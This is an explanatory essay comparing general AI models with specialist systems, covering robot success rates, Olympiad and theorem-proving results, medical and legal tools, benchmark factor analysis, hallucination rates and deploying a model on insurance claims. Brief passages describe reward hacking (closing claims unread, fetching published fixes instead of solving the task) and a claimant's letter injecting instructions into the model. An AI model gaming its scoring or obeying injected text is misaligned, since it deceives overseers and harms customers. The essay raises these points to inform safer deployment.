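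A 96% success rate means an average of 40 failures per 1,000 operations. At one operation every 30 seconds, that is a failure about every 12.5 minutes. If failures are independent, most runs of 1,000 would have between 28 and 52. In practice they probably cluster, because a badly filled bin can cause several in a row.

The importance of those failures depends on what DeepMind counted as an operation. If it was a single bracket, only about 66% of ten-bracket trays would be entirely correct (0.96¹⁰). If it was a whole tray of ten, the failure rate per bracket would be only about 0.4%. The certainty of the result also depends on the number of attempts. A result of 48 successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 99%, while 960 in 1,000 is compatible with roughly 95% to 97%. The news reports give neither the unit nor the number of attempts.

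Whether 96% is good enough then depends on how much time the failures waste. Suppose each success saves a worker ten seconds. Over 1,000 attempts, the 960 successes save 9,600 seconds, so the 40 failures can waste up to 240 seconds each before the robot loses more time than it saves. A bracket that drops back into the bin would waste much less than four minutes, but a wrong bracket that nobody notices until it reaches the car could waste much more. For this kind of work, a reliable way to detect failures may be as valuable as a higher success rate.

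Getting from 96% to 99.9% would require cutting failures from 40 in 1,000 to one. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Parada added that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. This fits the earlier result on 100 simulated household jobs, where specialised models beat a shared one. Training a separate copy of a broad model for each factory would reduce this trade-off, but each copy would take weeks of work.

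Moving a robot into a new place also requires safety work. Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that steers the robot away from hazards as it moves. In DeepMind's tests, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The model runs on remote servers, so the robot has to wait for its commands to cross a network. The smaller On-Device models avoid this delay.

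### Other developers and outside tests

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, has put more emphasis on unfamiliar homes. Its model π0.5, from April 2025, learned household jobs from about 400 hours of recordings by mobile robots, along with much more data from other robots and the web. The researchers then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Its performance in new locations improved as they added more training locations, and with about 100 it came close to a version that had trained in the test locations. Enough variety in the training locations can therefore replace some of the training for a particular place, at least for tidying up, where a misplaced plate does little harm.

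The company has also used additional training to improve reliability. In November 2025 it introduced π*0.6, which improves at a chosen job through practice and human corrections. On some of the hardest jobs, including making espresso, this training more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Mercedes-Benz's robots reached 96% in a broadly similar way, starting with a general model followed by weeks of specialisation.

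Physical Intelligence followed this with π0.7 in April 2026. Utomo notes that the company charts the model's results for each task relative to a specialist trained by reinforcement learning. This is a useful test of how much quality is lost by using a general model, but readers can't work out how often the robot fails without the specialist's own success rate. Figure, another American developer, demonstrated its Helix 02 model in January 2026 with a four-minute video of a humanoid dealing with a dishwasher, and published no success rates. A robot with almost any failure rate could produce a single good run. DeepMind has been unusually open by comparison, and its 36% result on light bulbs doesn't show that its rivals do better.

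Nobody can rank the latest models from these figures, because each company chose its own tasks, objects and definition of success. The general AI model that succeeded in 104 of 108 trials with real robot arms also has a 96% success rate, but completing a laboratory trial is different from placing parts on a production line.

Independent tests in unfamiliar laboratories have produced lower scores. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on their own robot with their own objects. On average, it made about 42% progress on a task. It usually approached the right object sensibly, but it sometimes froze partway through, misjudged heights, or failed when the researchers reworded an instruction.

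RoboArena, also from 2025, spreads the testing across seven academic institutions that use the same type of arm. Each evaluator sets up a scene and writes an instruction, then runs two models without knowing which is which and records the better one. The first round had more than 600 comparisons among seven models. The method prevents developers from choosing favourable scenes, and it ranked the models more accurately than conventional tests at a single site. However, a factory owner can't learn from a ranking how often the best model will drop a part, and because every site uses the same type of arm, RoboArena doesn't test how the models perform on new bodies.

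These tests are more than a year old, and the models have improved since. The tests were possible because Physical Intelligence had released the weights of π0. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to DeepMind's partners, so outside laboratories can't yet run it with robots and objects of their own choosing.

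## General language models compared with specialist systems

DeepMind's robots reached 96% in a car factory only after weeks of training for that one job. General models are more likely to match specialists at text-based work, because pretraining covers much of the subject matter and nobody has to adapt the model to a new robot body. Programming and mathematics also have clear scoring, so most of the close comparisons come from contests in those fields.

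A specialist system may have extra training in its field, a scaffold designed for that field, or both. Many systems that their developers call general also have a little of each. A fair comparison would give both systems the same scaffold and the same amount of computing, but hardly any comparisons do this.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems, each divided into subtasks and worth up to 100 points, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's report *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the IOI to compare a tailored system, o1-ioi, with a later general model, o3.

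OpenAI made o1-ioi from its general reasoning model o1 by continuing reinforcement learning on programming problems and adding a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with a set of test inputs. This procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on those inputs, ranked the groups using a learned score and penalties for errors, and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask. The researchers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.

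At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have earned 156 on average, so the system's selection method added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold threshold, which shows that it had written good enough programs but failed to select them for its 50 submissions.

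OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for gold. During training, o3 had learned part of the hand-designed method without anyone programming it in. It wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then compared its outputs with those of a faster one.

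Ratings on CodeForces, a site for programming contests, show what each addition to o1 was worth:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full hand-designed strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and three quarters of that gain came from a hand-designed scaffold. The next general model, o3, then beat the specialised one by 510 points. But o3 had much more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, and nobody tried the scaffold on it. The result is good evidence that a tailored system can go out of date within months, but weaker evidence that tailoring has stopped helping.

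A newer study from the chip company NVIDIA tests that more directly. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small and a large general model on worked solutions to contest problems. They also trained the small one with reinforcement learning. They then measured the share of available points each model earned at the 2025 IOI with one attempt per problem.

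| Model | Before specialised training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion weights) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion weights) | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (a general model) | 66.0% | – |

Specialised training more than doubled the small model's score, taking it above the large model's score without that training. It improved the large model much less, and neither model matched GLM-5.2. Ficek and colleagues then used GLM-5.2 to write new training solutions for the large model, which raised its score to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's.

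In the 2026 contest, however, this specialist scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27 under the same time and submission limits. The system ran on up to 760 graphics processors, which the students did not have. In each of five rounds, its scaffold generates 200 programs per problem, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the scores to guide the next round. The researchers enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs for the contest. Five later runs without the changes made for this contest averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495 to 545.8, so those changes made no clear difference.

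General models can use such scaffolds too. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe a scaffold that groups and ranks the programs a model writes. With it, gpt-oss-120b, a general model with public weights, reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems. Gold required 438.3 points, and the same model earns about 244 on a single attempt. Running GLM-5.2 in NVIDIA's scaffold on the same processors would show whether the specialised training still adds anything.

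### From AlphaProof to general models at the mathematics Olympiad

AlphaProof was a specialist system in almost every respect. DeepMind built it to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion weights that proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains. A search modelled on AlphaZero's uses these proposals to explore possible proofs.

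AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, but a prover needs a large supply of different problems. The researchers therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The main stage of training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's specialised chips for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on them before trying again.

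At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and the computation took two to three days, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

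A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini earned 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours per session. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that OpenAI's general model also earned 35 points, without using any tools. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth.

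The problems differed between the two years, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Luong and Lockhart also say that DeepMind gave Gemini extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general tips for IMO questions. Gemini was therefore a general model with a fair amount of specialisation, but it didn't need the translation into Lean, the separate geometry system or days of computing. DeepMind could also use the same family of models for other tasks. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that, two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in programming. AlphaProof couldn't have entered that contest because it only writes Lean proofs.

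By July 2026 the best general and specialist AI systems were getting perfect scores on maths Olympiad problems, so the scores could no longer show which was better. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a perfect score by a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that the official graders also gave Huawei's system 42 out of 42, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. In an investor's separate test with AI graders, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot scored 42, as did a system from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics.

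In formal proof, by contrast, specialist systems appear at first sight to be well ahead of general models. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's January 2026 leaderboard for Lean proofs. The specialised Aleph Prover had solved 668 problems and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581, while OpenAI's general model GPT-5 had solved 28.

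But Aleph Prover spent an average of $68 on each problem, and Seed-Prover used ten days of graphics processor time, while GPT-5 had one attempt with ten uses of a tool. Some specialists did worse than GPT-5 with far more attempts, including one that solved eight problems with 3,200 attempts at each. Combining a specialist with a general model seems to work well. The specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 problems by itself. Hilbert, which *LEAP* (2026) describes as a combination of Goedel-Prover-V2 and a general Gemini model, solved 462, though it also made about ten times as many attempts.

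### OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

In May 2026 OpenAI said that a general-purpose reasoning model, which it hadn't designed for mathematics, had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems.

The method matters more here than the number of papers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution averaged about three hours of computing. The prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included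 work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. The three-hour average covers only the results it found. If every attempt, including the failures, had taken three hours, the model would have used about 32 hours of computing per success. That is still very little for problems on which mathematicians have spent years. The model also moved from number theory to quantum physics without a new training run or scaffold. In the break-even rule, it had a huge C0 and a c of a few hours' computing, over a far wider range of problems than AlphaProof could handle.

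Some of the results addressed the best-known open problems. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes roughly n^ω steps with the best possible method. Mathematicians had proved that ω is at most about 2.37, and OpenAI's model lowered that limit to 2.25. All else being equal, this would cut the number of steps for a table with a million rows to about a fifth, but such methods have such large fixed overheads that nobody has found a practical use for this one. The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

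Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 of the papers and withdrew three others the day after release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers, and the other two depended on it. Mowshowitz notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. About 45% of all the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). So Lean, the language that DeepMind's specialist system was built around, is still useful for checking a general model's work.

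Outsiders can't yet repeat the procedure. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants to see people reproduce the results with the released model before he accepts that one agent and one prompt were enough, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He questions how much human help the model had, which a correct proof doesn't show.

### Medicine and law

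The cleanest way to test a medical model is to compare it with the general model it was built from. Daniel Jeong and colleagues did this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), choosing the best prompt for each model separately. On medical questions with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version did better in 12.1% of the comparisons and worse in 38.2%, and the rest were statistical ties. Some of the gains that developers had credited to medical training probably came from prompts that suited the medical model.

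*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) compares products that doctors use. Its 1,000 test items came from medical exam questions and from HealthBench, which scores replies to health queries against doctors' criteria. The general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all outscored the clinical assistants OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. GPT-5 scored highest, though its maker, OpenAI, also created HealthBench. The clinical products are mainly meant to find and cite medical literature, so a test of exam questions and conversation may miss much of what their customers pay for.

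An October 2025 study of legal research by the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with three legal products and a group of lawyers, and its scoring included the quality of sources. All four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. The legal products' clearest lead over ChatGPT was in citing suitable authorities. This lead probably comes more from the databases they search than from their language models, so a general model with access to the same databases might close the gap.

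### Where specialists still lead

General models do much worse when a task's inputs or outputs are not text or ordinary pictures. GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind introduced in 2023, describes the state of the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about 1.04 million points around the globe, or 236 million numbers. It takes in two such states, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Even at one token per number, a single state written as text would fill a million-token context window 236 times. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast, which consists of 40 states, in under a minute on a single chip.

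Language models' training also suits text better than measurement. If the right temperature is 271 and each number is one token, the usual loss depends only on the probability the model gave to 271, so it is the same whether the model put the rest on 270 or on 970. A weather model's loss grows with the size of the error, so the model learns that 270 is nearly right.

Predicting protein structure poses a similar problem with format. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks, along with related sequences from other species, and predicts the position of each atom in space. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom. Its network has geometry built in, so rotating the whole protein doesn't change the prediction. A general model could in principle write out the coordinates one digit at a time, but it would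 have to learn the geometry from data and would use far more computation on each protein.

These reasons don't apply to every specialised subject, because some technical fields consist mostly of text. A benchmark from 2026 includes examples of such fields as well as technical fields that rely less on text.

### Letting a general model choose a specialist

A general model may be able to use a specialist instead of replacing it. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested whether agents built on language models can do this. They put each agent in a closed computing environment with several published scientific models, each with a short note giving its name and links to its paper and code. The agent had to decide which specialist to use, if any, then write the code to run it within 5 to 20 minutes.

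In two of the four tasks, the agent had to estimate how far the light of 20 galaxies had shifted towards red, which indicates their distance, and answer 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. In the other two, it had to recognise promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on) and predict how RNA strands fold. The main experiment tested 432 combinations of instructions, time limits and language models, each run five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

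| Task and measure | Specialist | Language model alone | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshift (R²) | 0.753 | −2.701 | −0.109 |
| Promoters (correlation) | 0.746 | −0.030 | 0.625 |
| RNA folding (F1) | 0.735 | 0.000 | 0.628 |
| Astronomy questions (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.967 | 0.685 |

A perfect score is 1 on every measure. On the three tasks with images or sequences, the language model alone was useless. Its R² for predicting galaxy redshifts was far below zero, meaning it did much worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. The agents did much better by running the specialist systems.

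Wiedmann and colleagues report how much of the gap between the language model's score and the specialist's the agents closed. This is the normalised score with the language model, instead of random play, as the baseline. The agents closed 75% of the gap on redshift, 84% on promoters and 85% on RNA. The redshift figure is misleading because the language model's starting score was so bad that an agent could close three quarters of the gap and still do worse than guessing the average every time. More than half of the completed redshift runs failed to beat that guess by a clear margin.

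The astronomy questions tested whether agents trust specialists too readily. AstroSage, the specialist model, is an older one with 8 billion weights, and newer general language models have overtaken it. The agents could have answered 97% of the questions themselves. Instead they used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, even when their instructions didn't mention it, and got 68.5% right.

Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist must be better, or that they explore too little. The setup may also have encouraged this by surrounding the agent with specialists and calling it a research agent. A test of 20 questions with known answers would easily have revealed the mistake, since the language model would get about 19 right and AstroSage about 13. But somebody has to supply those answers, and the agent has to make the comparison. In a further experiment, the researchers gave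 agents a tool that scored their answers against the correct ones, and astronomy results barely improved. Agents could see a poor score and still not try answering the questions themselves.

Telling agents to check their work had little effect on the other tasks either. Strong instructions raised the share of runs that checked answers against a reference from 19% to 22%. About three quarters of runs checked only the format. Giving agents the scoring tool roughly tripled the share that checked against a reference. Telling agents which specialist system to use and how to run it helped more than using a larger language model or allowing more time, and it reduced the cost of a run.

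A developer who wants to use specialists as tools would therefore do better to run the comparison in advance than to let the agent choose. The developer would also need to repeat the comparison as general models improve. AstroSage's developers had presented it as matching GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024, but two years later it was a poor choice. The agents here mostly used medium-sized open models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may choose better.

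### Is ability one thing?

Success in mathematics, programming and medicine could mean that general models have one underlying ability that improves everything at once. Psychologists have a method for studying such questions, called factor analysis, which they developed because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It works on a table with a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark. After putting every column on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the simplest version assumes that

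score of model i on benchmark j = λ_j · g_i + e_ij

Here g_i is the model's general ability, also scaled to a variance of 1. The loading λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e_ij is everything else, including special skill and luck. If the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which lets the method measure general ability without observing it directly.

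If three benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, a single general-ability factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduces them exactly, because each correlation is the product of two loadings (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). Squaring each loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% overall.

The figures for real models are usually higher. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a related method and found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three together about 97%.

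These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the table. If general ability has a variance of 9 across a mixture of small and large models, and the rest of the score has a variance of 1, the common factor explains 90%. Among the leading models alone, general ability might have a variance of 1, and the share would fall to 50%. A common factor also doesn't have to come from a single mechanism inside the network. Developers with more money can buy more computing power and better data for every subject, which raises all the scores together.

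Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the same idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Many models have never taken the same tests, and an average would favour those with easier ones. The index therefore estimates an ability C for each model, together with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that the predicted scores fit the known ones as well as possible:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

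Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points and GPT-6 Astra 169. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 80% for Fable and 71% for Astra. If the difficulty were 120, both would score above 99%, and their scores would barely differ.

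The index is useful for following progress over the years, but it gives each model a single score, which hides differences in what models do well. Epoch examined those differences in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After general ability, the next pattern in the scores was that some models were good at working as agents but weaker at images and mathematics, while others had the opposite strengths. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group. For someone choosing a model for one job, that difference may matter more than a few points on the index.

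### Guessing and judgement

Leading models differ widely in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a large set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the company reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

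Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 out of 100 questions. If one answers wrongly, instead of declining, on 59% of the questions it doesn't know, it gives about 30 wrong answers. At a rate of 4%, the other gives two. Their accuracy is identical. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows more, because a model that always declined would have a rate of zero. But a lawyer or doctor may care more about the 28 extra mistakes than about a small difference in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on Epoch's index in November, so a single measure of capability can fail to reveal this problem.

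Models have also done poorly at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a human expert would agree 77% of the time. This task is entirely text, so the lack of quick, precise control that caused untuned Gemini's failures at video games can't explain the result.

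The difficulty is probably that no program can check whether a research proposal is promising. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how good the labels can be. Ability at problems with checkable answers may not carry over to research proposals, just as mathematics training did little for logic puzzles.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Astra scored slightly below chance and two other recent models scored near it. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Astra's result doesn't show that it systematically prefers the weaker proposal. For the same reason, the best model's 60% in August was barely distinguishable from guessing.

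## The engineering needed to put a general model to work on a new job

A general model that can prove theorems still can't settle an insurance claim until the insurer supplies its rules, access to its records and authority to pay. Most organisations provide these things without changing the model's weights. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners in 26 fields, reports that 70% of agents in use rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model instead of tuning one.

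### Putting a model on a claims desk

Suppose a home insurer wants a model to handle claims for water damage. Each claim comes with a form, photographs, a plumber's report and one or more repair estimates. The model has to decide whether the policy covers the damage, calculate the payment and write to the customer.

The work starts with claims handlers writing down the rules they normally apply from habit, such as how to tell a burst pipe, which the policy covers, from a slow leak, which it doesn't. They also have to say which document to follow when two conflict. The start-up Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from company acquisitions (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). The best model averaged 51%, and a common error was relying on information that later documents had replaced. A revised repair estimate in a claims file could easily lead to the same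 mistake.

Engineers then connect the model to the policy database, the claims system and the payment system. For each one, they write a small program that the model can call and a description of what the program does. If the claims system is too old to accept commands from other programs, the model may have to operate it by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

Permissions limit what the model can do with these connections. It might be allowed to read any document attached to the current claim but no other customer's file, draft a refusal but not send it, and approve payments up to $1,000. The software should enforce these limits, because a model sometimes ignores its instructions, and a claimant's letter could contain instructions that the model follows. If the payment program rejects anything above $1,000, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

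Before the system handles real money, the insurer needs a test set, such as 300 closed claims with known outcomes. Claims handlers have to recheck the old decisions, since some will be wrong, and add rare cases. If the model gets 285 right, it scores 95%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The insurer should keep a second set unused until the end, because people adjust the instructions to suit the claims they have been testing on.

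Error handling covers missing documents, failed connections and loops in which the model repeats itself. It also includes choosing which claims to send to a person. With 10,000 claims a month, a 95% success rate means 500 mistakes. If claims handlers review the 2,000 claims on which the model's answers seem least certain, and these include 400 of the mistakes, 100 still get through. After launch, handlers keep checking a random sample of decisions, because a hard winter or a new policy can bring claims unlike those in the test set.

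| Step | What people do | When the insurer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Handlers write down the rules | The rules carry over, but the wording may need changes |
| Documents and tools | Engineers build the connections | Most connections carry over |
| Permissions | Managers set the limits | Managers decide whether to keep them |
| Test set | Handlers choose and check claims | The claims carry over, but every test runs again |
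| Error handling | Engineers and handlers study failures | Much of this work recurs, since the new model fails differently |
| Monitoring | Handlers review samples | Review continues, with larger samples at first |

Engineering that helped an older model can be unhelpful for a better one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares parts of a scaffold, also called a harness, across four models. A planning step helped weaker models succeed more often. For stronger models, it mostly lowered the cost, and their success rate fell slightly. An insurer that added such a step for last year's model would have to test whether this year's model still needs it.

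### What happens in practice

Organisations mostly limit how much their agents do without human involvement. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest problem. One reason for the caution is that the chance of failure grows with each step. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 50-step task 61%.

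Many AI projects are abandoned or never reach full use. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in a 2025 survey that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Researchers at MIT's Project NANDA reported the same year that only 5% of custom-built AI tools had reached full use. The fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days to get from a pilot to full use, while large ones took nine months or more. The MIT figures come from a fairly small set of interviews and questionnaires, and the researchers used a demanding standard for success. Still, they plausibly blamed tools that didn't fit the way people worked and didn't learn from corrections, more than the quality of the models.

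Both surveys are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. Better models should reduce the time spent on instructions and error handling. They do less to reduce the time an insurer spends agreeing on who may see medical records or getting an old database to accept requests.

### Five ways to adapt the model, from cheap to expensive

Prompting takes the least work. Handlers can revise a prompt in minutes and read it to see what instructions the model has. The model has to process the text again for every claim, as it does with an agent's notes, although providers usually charge less for repeated text.

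Retrieval helps when the relevant material is too long for the prompt. A search program adds passages from the insurer's policy documents to each request. Typically, a network turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the program picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. When a policy changes, engineers can then replace the document instead of the model. But if the search returns last year's wording, the model may apply it correctly and still get the claim wrong, so engineers have to test the search separately.

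A scaffold built for the job divides the work into steps and uses ordinary code for some of them. For an insurance claim, code could check that the policy was in force when the damage happened, subtract the customer's excess and block a second payment of the same invoice. The model would read the plumber's report and judge the cause of the damage.

Low-rank fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of added weights. Much of a network consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. If W is one of them, the method leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

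new matrix = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to eight, and B expands those eight into a correction to W's output. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

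A model with 128 such matrices needs about 8.4 million trained numbers, or 17 megabytes at two bytes each. An insurer can therefore keep one general model and a small file for each type of claim. Training still has to run examples through the whole network, so the saving is mostly in memory and storage. Restricting changes to eight directions can also limit how much the model learns. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned less programming and mathematics from low-rank tuning than from full fine-tuning, though they also retained more of their earlier abilities. Because B and A correct one particular W, the insurer has to train them again when it changes models.

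Reinforcement learning on a purpose-built environment usually costs the most. The environment might be a working copy of the claims system, filled with invented customers, and each task needs a program or written standard to score the outcome. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and about $20,000 for a copy of a website. They also cite an estimate of $2,400 per task for computing during training. At those prices, 500 tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million to write and another $1.2 million to train on.

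The tasks have to be the right difficulty. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start, and one suggested dropping a task when the rate reaches about 70%.

The scoring also has to be hard to cheat. A model rewarded for closing claims may learn to close them without reading them. Such shortcuts are common in software tests. When Liu and Han (2026) let two families of models use the web during one of these tests in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts instead of working it out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

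### How much difference the scaffold makes

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Several comparisons from 2026 found large effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 percentage points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and Liu and Han cite spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points in other work. But in the study with the 27.4-point spread, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. Much of the difference in such comparisons may therefore come from how carefully someone connected the scaffold to the test.

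Liu and Han tested how much of the remaining difference was luck. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many runs unchanged. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. On the 45 hardest, repeating a run changed whether the model passed or failed on 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed the result on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, most differences between scaffolds were within 5 points, and no scaffold did best with every model.

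With Qwen3.8-27B, however, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the larger set. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With a different model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An insurer therefore can't safely choose a scaffold based on results from a model it doesn't use.

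*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the view that established coding scaffolds are nearly interchangeable. Across three models and three scaffolds, the choice of task explains 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares depend on what the researchers compared. All three models were strong, so including a weak one would have made the model's share larger. The researchers also tested only scaffolds that were finished products, so the result can't show how well a model would perform without one.

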